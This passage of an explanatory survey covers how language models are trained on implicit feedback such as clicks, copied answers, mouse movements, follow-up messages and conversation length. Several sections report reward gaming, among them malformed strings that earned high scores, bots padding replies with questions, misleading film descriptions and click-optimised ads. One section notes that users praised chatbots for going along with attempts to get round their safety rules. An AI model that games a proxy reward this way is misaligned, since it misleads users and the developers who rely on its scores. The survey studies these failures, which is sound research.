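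Clicks were used only to pick out titles that were probably what the shopper wanted. The model was then rewarded for each word of the translation that also appeared in the shopper's query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", another Spanish word for it. The model was rewarded for "bicicleta" but not for "cerradura", so it could learn which word shoppers use. Trained on this reward alone, the model would have learned to write only query words, so the team combined the reward with ordinary training on the logged translations.

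The resulting model reached 34.52 BLEU, six points above its starting point. Nearly all of that gain came from imitation, since a model that treated every logged translation as correct and ignored the query words reached 34.39. Training only on the titles that contained every query word gave 34.17, about the same as training on a random selection of that size. The query words had a clearer effect on vocabulary. Translated titles contained 46% of the query words with the original model, 63% after imitation and 68% with the word-level reward, compared with 65% for the system that had produced the log.

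Behaviour therefore helped when it carried specific information, in this case the shopper's own word for a product. It is less certain how much the clicks themselves contributed, because the study used only clicked titles and did not compare them with ignored ones. The study also did not run a live test, so it is unknown whether shoppers found products more easily.

### Advertisements on Facebook

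*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's live test of AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser may run up to five versions. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The training data came from an older tool with which advertisers tested several texts of their own for the same advertisement. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so the team attributed differences in click rate to the text. They kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, in which the text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. A reward model then learned to give each text a score $r$ such that

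$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in RLHF. The team first tried to predict click rates directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance, probably partly because the click rates are noisy. A text shown 2,000 times with a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take eight, so chance alone can easily reverse the order of two similar texts. The delivery system may also have shown the versions to somewhat different people.

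The reward model removed the need for importance weights. The team trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They added a KL penalty, and also a length penalty because the texts tended to grow too long. The text still eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while its score kept rising, so they chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human comparisons. They did not use clicks on AdLlama's own texts for training.

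The test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 versions of advertisements. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model of the same size trained only to imitate selected advertisements. The click rate was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative increase of 6.7% ($p = 0.03$). Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Several other statistical models gave similar results, so there probably was an improvement.

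### Better advertisements or more enticing ones

An advertisement, like a headline, can attract more clicks by describing the product better or by promising more than the product delivers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used the click rate as a proxy for the purchase rate, because purchases are rare and their rate would be much noisier. They nonetheless call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which is true only if the extra visitors are about as likely to buy as the others. If 1,000 clicks used to bring 50 sales and 1,067 clicks now bring the same 50, an advertiser who pays by the click is paying more for the same sales.

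The study's other main measure was how advertisers used the tool. Those with AdLlama created 19.9 versions on average, compared with 16.8 in the control group, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, and it is some evidence that the texts were usable, because advertisers had to approve each one. The extra versions also make the main result harder to interpret, because the delivery system had more to choose from and may have found a more successful one even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

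An advertiser's approval gives some protection against text that misdescribes the product, but advertisers also want clicks. The study did not ask Facebook users what they thought of the advertisements or the pages they reached. A later system, *RELATE* (2026), trains an advertising model on a reward that includes the rate of purchases or other desired actions, along with quality and diversity. That should reduce the reward for advertisements that attract clicks but don't lead to those actions.

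### Suggested questions in chatbots

Many chatbots offer follow-up questions that the user can send with one click. Companies have trained models to write these suggestions, and their studies contain more evidence about quality than Meta's.

Clicks on suggestions are noisy, and users ignore most of what they see. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025), which describes one such system, therefore advises against using raw clicks to label whole lists of suggestions as good or bad, and first trains a model to predict each suggestion's click rate. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared raw clicks with predicted click rates on Baidu's assistant. They used each to build pairs of outputs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred output in a pair more likely relative to the other.

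| Training, for general follow-up questions | Change in click rate | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| DPO on raw clicks | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| DPO on predicted click rates | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Full system, which also rewards diversity | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

Raw clicks were nearly useless for this purpose, even though the click predictor had also learned from clicks. One advantage of the predictor is that it averages over many users and accounts for each suggestion's position in the list. The model trained on its predictions wrote more relevant suggestions, but they were much more alike, because suggestions with high click rates tend to follow the same patterns. Adding a preference for diverse lists restored the variety and raised the click rate further. Min and colleagues mention live A/B tests but do not give their size or duration.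 The relevance and diversity scores come from another language model, GPT-4o.

As the suggestions change, the click predictor has to score texts unlike those it was trained on. Min and colleagues therefore retrain it after each round on the original clicks, using importance weights to emphasise suggestions that the new model is more likely to write. They clip these weights to a range around 1. Over several rounds, the improvement in click rate rose from 63% to 70.5% with retraining, but only to 64% with a fixed predictor.

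Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, trained reward models for ByteDance's chatbot Cici on 950,000 pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions. Users favoured the first suggestion in the list, so the team kept only clicks on lower ones and treated a suggestion above the clicked one as the rejected alternative. The final reward model chose the clicked suggestion 67% of the time, and did about as well on data from four weeks later. Its accuracy fell to 59% on suggestions from a model that had already been trained against a reward model, so a change in the model writing the suggestions reduced accuracy more than a month's change in what users asked about.

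In a seven-day live test, in which each version received 5% of Cici's traffic, the final model's click rate was 34% higher than that of a model given only a written prompt. Supervised training on clicked suggestions produced a 25% gain by itself. To measure quality, Yin and colleagues took 100 test conversations with three suggestions each, had a language model count the useful suggestions, and had six experts review the counts. The final model produced 80 more useful suggestions than the original, and the supervised model produced 39 more.

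Clicks and judged quality rose together here, which makes it less likely that the suggestions had merely become more tempting. Besides clicks, the team rewarded diversity, correct format and high scores from other models, and penalised suggestions that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Without that penalty, the quality gain halved, and the model sometimes wrote malformed strings that earned high scores. Neither ByteDance nor Baidu reports whether the answers to the suggested questions were useful to the people who clicked.

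### Film descriptions and the pooling of similar sentences

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, make importance weighting workable by limiting the policy to choosing a keyword for the prompt. The policy picks one of 1,000 keywords, such as "scifi" or "tragedy", to suit the user, and a fixed language model then writes a short description of a film. Each description therefore needs only one importance ratio, instead of one per token.

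With a thousand options, the weights are still volatile. Ordinary weighting also treats keywords as unrelated, even when two of them lead to almost the same sentence. The Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO) instead compares sentences using a kernel $K(s,s')$, a function that is large for similar sentences and falls towards zero as they become less alike. It measures the distance between sentences using the language model's internal representation of them.

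For a logged description $s$ with reward $r$, shown to a user and for a film that together make up the context $x$, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate how often the old policy would have produced something similar to $s$. This quantity, $\pi_0(\phi(s) \mid x)$, is the average of $K(s,s')$ over descriptions $s'$ that the old policy might have generated. A small network can learn to predict it before training starts.
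2. Draw a keyword $a$ from the current policy and let the language model write a new description $s'$ with it.
3. Calculate the similarity $K(s,s')$.
4. Change the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{K(s,s')}{\pi_0(\phi(s) \mid x)}\; r\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

A click on one description therefore raises the probability of every keyword that leads to a similar description, including keywords the old policy rarely chose.

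Suppose that "scifi" and "space" produce nearly identical descriptions of a film, unlike those from any other keyword. The old policy chose "scifi" 2% of the time and "space" 38%, while the new one chooses "scifi" 30% of the time and "space" 10%. Ordinary weighting gives a "scifi" record a weight of 15 and a "space" record a weight of 0.26. Pooling the two keywords gives all of these records a weight of 1, because both policies produce this kind of description 40% of the time. Pooling also weakens the requirement for common support, because the old policy only needs to have produced a similar description.

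Pooling similar sentences introduces bias. Suppose users click on the "scifi" version 12% of the time and on the "space" version 8% of the time. The new policy's click rate for these descriptions should then be 11%, but the pooled estimate is 8.2% because it averages the two versions in the old policy's proportions. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the main part of the bias comes from such differences within a group of similar sentences. The kernel's bandwidth determines how alike two sentences must be to count as similar. A wider bandwidth lowers the variance but raises the bias.

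In a simulation with numbers in place of sentences and 1,000 options, DSO did better with 500 records than the other methods did with 8,000. The film experiment used 50,000 records and a real language model, Mistral 7B. It measured how much each method raised a simulated score over descriptions written without a keyword. DSO's average gain over 25 runs was about five times that of the competing methods, which does not mean five times as many clicks.

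The experiment simulated all the users and their reactions. It started from real MovieLens ratings, which people had given to films rather than to descriptions. Mistral wrote a description of each film from its title, and a second model learned to predict from the user and the description whether the user had liked the film. The experiment then varied the descriptions and treated the second model's predictions as the users' reactions. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) tests a DSO-style policy on the same benchmark, so it adds no evidence from real readers.

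This simulation can reward misleading descriptions, because it estimates how much a user would like a film that fits the description, whether or not the description fits the actual film. For a user who loves tragedies, the policy might earn a high score by describing *Star Trek VI* as a tragedy. A real user might well click on that description and learn only afterwards that it was inaccurate.

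## Reward models from copied answers, and what a missing click means

ByteDance could treat an ignored suggestion as rejected because the user had picked another one from the same list. A chatbot usually shows only one answer. If the user reads it and leaves without copying it, the log is the same whether the answer was useless or what they needed.

Statisticians call such records positive-unlabelled data, in which some examples are certainly positive and each of the others may be positive or negative. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records. A diagnosis means the patient has the disease, but a missing diagnosis may only mean the patient never saw a doctor.

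Suppose a chatbot handles factual questions and open-ended chat, and 60% of users are satisfied with its answers in both. Satisfied users copy the answer 80% of the time after a factual question and 5% of the time in chat, and dissatisfied users never copy. The copy rates are then 48% and 3%, so a reward model that counts every uncopied answer as bad will score factual answers 16 times as high as chat, although users like both equally. The 80% and 5% are response propensities, the probability that a satisfied user performs the recorded action. They differ from the logging policy's probability, which YouTube had to estimate and which concerns what the system shows.

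This gap can do harm even if training only compares answers to the same prompt, because propensity can differ between those answers too. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email may copy a finished draft but not an explanation of what was wrong with their own draft, even if the explanation helped them more.

The probability that an uncopied answer is satisfactory is $0.12/0.52 = 0.23$ for factual answers and $0.57/0.97 = 0.59$ for chat answers. Since 60% of all chat answers are satisfactory, a missing copy in chat is hardly any evidence about whether the answer was satisfactory.

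Most methods for positive-unlabelled data assume that every positive example has the same propensity, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). Under this assumption, the developer only has to divide each copy rate by one constant. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the average propensity is 42.5%, and dividing by it gives satisfaction rates of 113% for factual questions and 7% for chat. With the correct propensities, which are difficult to find, each factual copy stands for 1.25 satisfied users and each chat copy for 20, and both satisfaction rates are 60%.

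### Four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues, who work at Xiaohongshu and several universities, try to learn the propensities from the same log as the preferences. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as a product,

$$Y = Y^* \times T,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user was satisfied, and $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to copy, meaning that they would have copied a satisfactory answer. Only $Y$ appears in the log. The two hidden variables define four groups, shown here for 100 answers of each kind in the example.

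| Group | Copied | Factual questions | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to copy | yes | 48 | 3 |
| Dissatisfied but inclined to copy | no | 32 | 2 |
| Satisfied but not inclined to copy | no | 12 | 57 |
| Dissatisfied and not inclined to copy | no | 8 | 38 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. From the prompt and the answer, one estimates the probability $\hat y$ that the user was satisfied, and the other the probability $\hat e$ that the user was inclined to copy. Each round of training has three steps:

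1. Calculate $\hat y$ and $\hat e$ for a batch of answers.
2. Assign every copied answer to the first group. Split each uncopied answer among the other three in proportion to $(1-\hat y)\hat e$, $\hat y(1-\hat e)$ and $(1-\hat y)(1-\hat e)$.
3. Hold these shares fixed. Move $\hat y$ towards the combined share of the two satisfied groups, and $\hat e$ towards the combined share of the two inclined groups.

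If the estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 for a factual question are correct, an uncopied answer gets shares of 62%, 23% and 15%. The preference network is therefore trained to treat that answer as 23% good rather than as a failure. After training, the preference network becomes the reward model. Bekker and colleagues had already used a very similar alternating procedure for general classification problems.

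Wang and colleagues prove that if the group shares equal the true probabilities, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective a developer would use if every user's satisfaction were visible. In the example, a copied answer counts as 1 and an uncopied one counts as its group's share, which gives $0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.23 = 0.60$ for factual questions and $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.59 = 0.60$ for chat. But the developer can't calculate the 0.23 without already knowing the 0.6 and the 0.8, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the correct shares.

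The derivation also assumes that nobody copies a bad answer, but people sometimes copy faulty code to show a colleague. It further assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, a user's satisfaction is independent of their inclination to copy. A student looking for text to paste into an essay may be both easier to satisfy and more inclined to copy.

### Can preference and propensity be separated?

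The log of factual questions reveals only the product, 0.48. Satisfaction of 60% and a propensity of 80% fit it perfectly, but so do 80% and 60%, or 100% and 48%. The alternating procedure does not choose between them. For any pair whose product matches the copy rate, the average target for $\hat y$ is

$$\hat y \hat e + (1 - \hat y \hat e)\,\frac{\hat y (1-\hat e)}{1 - \hat y \hat e} = \hat y,$$

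so the estimate stays where it is. If both estimates start at 0.5 and can adjust freely for each kind of conversation, they remain equal and settle at the square root of the copy rate. The estimated satisfaction is then 69% for factual questions and 17% for chat. That is closer to the truth than 48% and 3%, but it still makes chat look four times worse.

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call separating preference from propensity "clearly impossible in general". They prove that it is possible if both probabilities are logistic functions, which pass a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. Even then, the data does not show which function is preference and which is propensity. ImplicitRM has the same symmetry, because its two networks have the same inputs and design, and their objectives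 are the same with the networks' roles swapped.

Choosing between solutions that fit the data equally well requires outside knowledge. Bekker and colleagues require propensity to depend on fewer features than preference does. For example, a developer might assume that propensity depends only on the kind of conversation and that the best answers of each kind satisfy everyone. Under those assumptions, if users copy the best factual answers 80% of the time and the best chat answers 5% of the time, those rates are the propensities. ImplicitRM imposes no such restriction. Its networks may still tend towards some solutions over others, but the theory doesn't guarantee that those solutions are correct.

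Search engines have a similar problem, because users click a result only if they notice it and it is relevant. In an example from *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022), results A and B swap between first and second place, while C and D swap between third and fourth. If everyone notices the result in first place, the click rates determine how relevant A and B are. They also show that C is twice as relevant as D, but not how relevant either one is. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) finds that this problem can occur in large real datasets and that well-chosen interventions can fix it.

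A chatbot company could also run an experiment, such as making the copy button more prominent for some users. This would show how much the propensity changed but not its level, which the company could estimate by asking a random sample of chat users whether the answer satisfied them. If 60% say yes and 3% copy, the propensity is 5%.

### ImplicitRM on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated copying, not real copies. They derived the implicit feedback from three public datasets with explicit labels: helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, overall scores from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and ratings of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They divided the answers in each dataset into good and bad, marked some of the good ones as copied and hid all other labels from the reward model. The test data kept its true labels. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in those labels that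 the predictions explain.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Treating a missing copy as a sign of a bad answer clearly makes the reward model less accurate here. ImplicitRM's lead over the best competitor is smaller than its lead over the naive method, and on two of the three datasets a competitor had a lower average absolute error. The lead over the naive method grows as copies become rarer. On UltraFeedback, the difference in $R^2$ rose from about 0.10 when 90% of good answers were copied to about 0.65 when 10% were.

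However, the simulation leaves out the variation in propensity that motivated the method. It set the probability of acting from the label alone, at 1 for a good answer and 0.5 for a bad one, and then hid or restored copies at random to reach the chosen rate. All good answers in a dataset therefore had the same propensity, rather than propensities as different as 80% and 5%. Accuracy fell when the team froze the propensity network, and they take this as evidence that propensities differed between answers. But a frozen network could also do badly because its average is wrong.

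The team also used the reward models to train language models for safety. With ImplicitRM's rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe answers to 92.6% of the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, compared with 83.8% with the naive reward model and 90.6% with the best competitor. In this experiment, a "copy" meant that the dataset rated an answer as relatively harmless, whereas a real user who asks for malware is more likely to copy the answer that works.

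### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse movements avoid part of this problem, because nearly everyone who reads a long answer on a computer has to scroll. Chang and colleagues could check this behaviour against their workers' ratings.

Their reward model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, its accuracy was 63% with mouse data alone, 61% with gaze data alone and 64% with both. Useful clues included how long workers spent on an answer and how far they read. The 64% is probably slightly too high, because the team selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%, still above the 55% for models that had only the text.

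The team then used the reward models' choices to train eight small language models with a form of DPO that gives confident choices more weight. GPT-4.1 mini scored the small models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Rewards from mouse data raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for text alone, 0.11 for gaze and 0.19 for mouse and gaze together. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

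Training directly on the workers' ratings gained only 0.11 points. This is odd because the mouse-based model had learned to predict those ratings and got more than a third of them wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that the ratings came without a measure of confidence, so they had to use ordinary DPO. Some of the mouse-based model's advantage over the ratings may therefore come from the training method. That does not explain its advantage over the text-based model, because both models used the same weighting.

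Human judges compared answers that one of the eight models gave to 30 prompts. They found an improvement with the combined mouse and gaze rewards and none with the text-based rewards, but they did not assess the mouse-only version that had done best.

This reward model needs a recording of somebody reading the answer, so it can't score answers nobody has read. Each new round of training would need new readers. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

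### Follow-up messages

Users can say what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, but a missing copy or a mouse trail doesn't provide that information. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting as negative feedback any message that rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare.

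Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users praised the model for going along. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers that broke those rules.

Using a model to find the feedback added more noise. With the researchers' improved instructions, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

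The team compared two training methods. The first favoured answers that users had praised over those they had criticised. The second trained the model to imitate new answers written by a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, some of which took the user's criticism into account. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench of longer requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks.

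| Training on WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Favour praised over criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

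Liu and colleagues suggest that using the criticism did not help on WildBench because its requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows clear requests less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and random requests were enough for that.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the graders. They asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, they asked another model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

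This weakens the case against follow-up messages, but the evidence has its own problems. A language model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed with human verdicts only slightly more than chance would predict. The study revised individual answers and did not train a model on them. It also kept only the 48% of criticisms that an automatic filter classed as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful, but a developer should not conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan.

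*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that uses a user's follow-up message to reward each token in the original answer, without needing to classify the message as praise or criticism. It shows the model the follow-up and recalculates each token's probability. If a token's probability was $p$ before and is $q$ afterwards, its reward is $\log(q/p)$, which is negative when the follow-up makes the token less likely.

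If the user complains about a long answer to a yes-or-no question, the padding becomes less probable and training discourages it. An irrelevant follow-up should change the probabilities very little. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised all five of Qwen3-8B's benchmark scores, including from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on difficult maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on those prompts. This training was off-policy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, and the team could not correct for that without those models' probabilities.

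Even a perfect reading of follow-up messages would miss users who do not write one. The 14,000 conversations came from a set of about 20,000, and the other 6,000 ended after a single answer. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, in the same set, dissatisfaction is visible in 12% of cases and satisfaction in 5%. Most users therefore show neither, and complaints are over-represented among those who react.

Users who do write again often hide their dissatisfaction. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the follow-up messages, 17.8% came after such an answer. The researchers trained small language models to detect these messages and measured average precision, roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.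 Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best model scored 33% when given the user's message and 32% when given only the chatbot's answer.

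## Two chatbots rewarded for longer conversations

A developer who can't tell from a single reply whether a user was satisfied can instead measure how long the conversation lasted. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) made conversation length one of several rewards for small research chatbots at MIT. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) gave conversation length a much larger role on Chai, a commercial app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

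### Learning from a fixed record

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots of different designs on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They calculated rewards from the text. The reward was higher if users wrote cheerful messages, grew more cheerful during the conversation, typed "ha", wrote many words or kept talking for many turns. It was also higher if the bot stayed close to the meaning of the user's message or asked questions. Length had the smallest weight, at 12% of the total.

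The team wanted to test each new bot before the public met it, so they used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record without trying new outputs on users. Importance weights would have been extremely volatile here, because the 40 bots wrote very differently from the one in training. The team started instead from Q-learning, which does without such weights. It trains a network to predict $Q(s,a)$, the total reward still to come if the bot adds token $a$ to the conversation $s$. For each recorded step, it moves the prediction towards

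$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step and $s'$ is the conversation after it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula takes the maximum because a good bot would go on to choose the best next token.

Taking the maximum also makes the learner overestimate values. Suppose that every possible next token is really worth 1, and that the network's predictions are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The bots in this study chose from 20,000 tokens. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20,000 predictions will be about 1.4, and the learner will treat that as the value of the next step. It then trains its predictions for earlier steps towards this inflated value, and the errors build up.

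A bot that is talking to people corrects such mistakes, because it tries the overrated reply, receives less reward than predicted and lowers its prediction. An offline learner cannot try the reply, so the mistake remains. Its predictions are also least reliable for replies that are rare or missing in the log, so training pushes it towards replies that have had little or no testing. Q-learning may give the most credit to an item missing from the log, whereas such an item could receive no credit in YouTube's ten-item simulation.

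Jaques and colleagues trained one bot with plain Q-learning. It asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Questions earned a reward whether or not they made sense, and the log contained few replies like these, so there was little evidence of how badly people would react to them.

### KL-control and pessimistic estimates

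The main remedy was KL-control, which applies a KL penalty at every token. The reference model $p$ was a language model that had learned ordinary dialogue from film scripts and Reddit. Instead of the reward alone, the bot $\pi$ maximises the sum over tokens of

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $c$ sets how much the penalty matters relative to the reward. The team used $c = 2$. A token with a probability of 10% under the language model has a logarithm of −2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001% has a logarithm of −11.5. To become as likely as the first token, the second would need a predicted reward 18.4 points higher. A question earned at most one point before weighting, so only an enormous overestimate could make the bot write gibberish.

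The final term, $-\log \pi$, rewards the bot for keeping its options open, because chatbots tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

One version of KL-control also replaces the maximum in the learning target. With $c = 1$, for simplicity, the replacement is

$$\log \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')}.$$

Suppose the ordinary tokens are all worth 1, and the network wrongly predicts 5 for a token that the language model would produce one time in a million. The maximum is 5, but this formula gives a value barely above 1 because it weights the rare token by its probability.

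The team also made the estimates of future reward pessimistic. They calculated each one five times, using dropout to switch off a different random part of the network each time, and kept the lowest result. For a reply that the data covers well, the five results should be close together, so the lowest is not much below the average. For an unfamiliar reply, they may be 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the learner uses −1.

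KL-control keeps the bot close to realistic language, but the log contains only 14,232 replies, so most sensible sentences remain untested.

### How people rated the bots

Ninety crowd workers chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with about three times as much data, 80 workers and at least six turns per chat. The table adds up the five ratings, so scores can range from 5 to 35. The margins of error are between 1 and 2 points.

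| Training method | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic estimates | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Q-learning that picks among tokens drawn from the language model | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| KL-control with the maximum | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| KL-control without the maximum | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Language model without reinforcement learning | not reported | 16.0 |

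KL-control was clearly better than plain Q-learning in both studies, while pessimistic estimates alone made little difference. But the language model without reward training did best of all. In the 2020 study, the KL-control bots raised the measured reward, drawing more laughter and cheerful messages than the language model, but made the conversation worse: people rated them lower and gave them fewer upvotes. Jaques and colleagues found that the bots repeated themselves more, and suspect that they had narrowed their replies to the few kinds that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

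The team also trained bots on one reward at a time. In the 2019 study, the bot rewarded for users' positive emotion scored highest, at 15.4, followed by the one rewarded for asking questions, at 14.7. Conversation length was in the middle, at 13.6, and explicit upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals work better than votes, which users rarely gave. The second study supports this less well, because votes scored 14.5, slightly above users' positive emotion at 14.4 and laughter at 14.3. The best single reward, at 15.5, was for avoiding repetition, which is measured from the bot's text rather than the user's reaction.

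The second study dropped conversation length as a reward. The team had checked each candidate reward against the replies that users upvoted, and conversation length was no higher for those replies than for others.

Some bots did not learn to produce the reactions they were rewarded for. The one rewarded for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one rewarded for getting users to write more became very polite, but new users did not write more to it. All the bots trained on users' reactions came to use more cheerful, supportive language, presumably because people in the log had responded well to it.

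### Chai's labels

Irvine and colleagues used far more data and a simpler method. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. They released a dataset of 50 million rows, each containing one reply, the conversation before it and a record of what the user did next.

The first label was 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after a reply, which counted as engaging, and 0 otherwise. In a conversation with $N$ replies, the first $N-K$ got 1 and the last $K$ got 0. The second label was 0 if the user pressed the button to ask for another version of the reply, and 1 if not. The third was 1 only if the first two were both 1.

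A reward model learned to predict the label. It was usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, far smaller than the chatbot. Chai used it for best-of-N sampling, with four candidate replies to each message.

According to Chai Research, users asked for another version of about 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. Users who edited a reply were usually very frustrated, having already tried several versions. Ratings were also less informative, because 84% gave the maximum of four stars. Reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%.

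### The live tests

Irvine and colleagues first compared the average conversation length of randomly assigned groups over about twelve hours. They then tested the most promising reward models for 30 days, with at least 10,000 new users per group.

Training the reward model on more data made conversations longer. Between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length over a chatbot without a reward model. With 24 million rows, the gain was about 50%, although 14 points of that came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model received as input. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. The largest gain the paper reports for any version is 70%.

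The 30-day test compared the three labels. All figures are changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for another version | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Continue and not ask for another version | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

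The paper's abstract says that conversations up to 70% longer translate into more than 30% better retention, but those figures come from different tests, and conversations were only 17% longer in the test with the 30% gain. The label that lengthened conversations most also improved retention least, so conversation length is a poor guide even for a company that cares only about retention. The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows may not really differ, but 12% and 25% probably do.

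One explanation is that a user who asks for another version has usually judged the reply, but one who leaves may have done so without judging it.

The 30% is also a relative increase. For example, if 10% of new users were still active on day 30 without the reward model, 13% would still be active with it. The paper does not give the actual percentages.

Conversation length also depended on response speed, not only on the text. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. Choosing from eight replies instead of four lengthened them by 7%, so a two-second delay would have cancelled most of that gain. The team kept four replies to limit cost and delay.

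The average excludes the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long would dominate the average, so the team counted only those with at most 100 messages. That is statistically sensible, but if a new model turned a 90-message conversation into a 900-message one, the conversation would disappear from the results.

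### Which reply gets the credit

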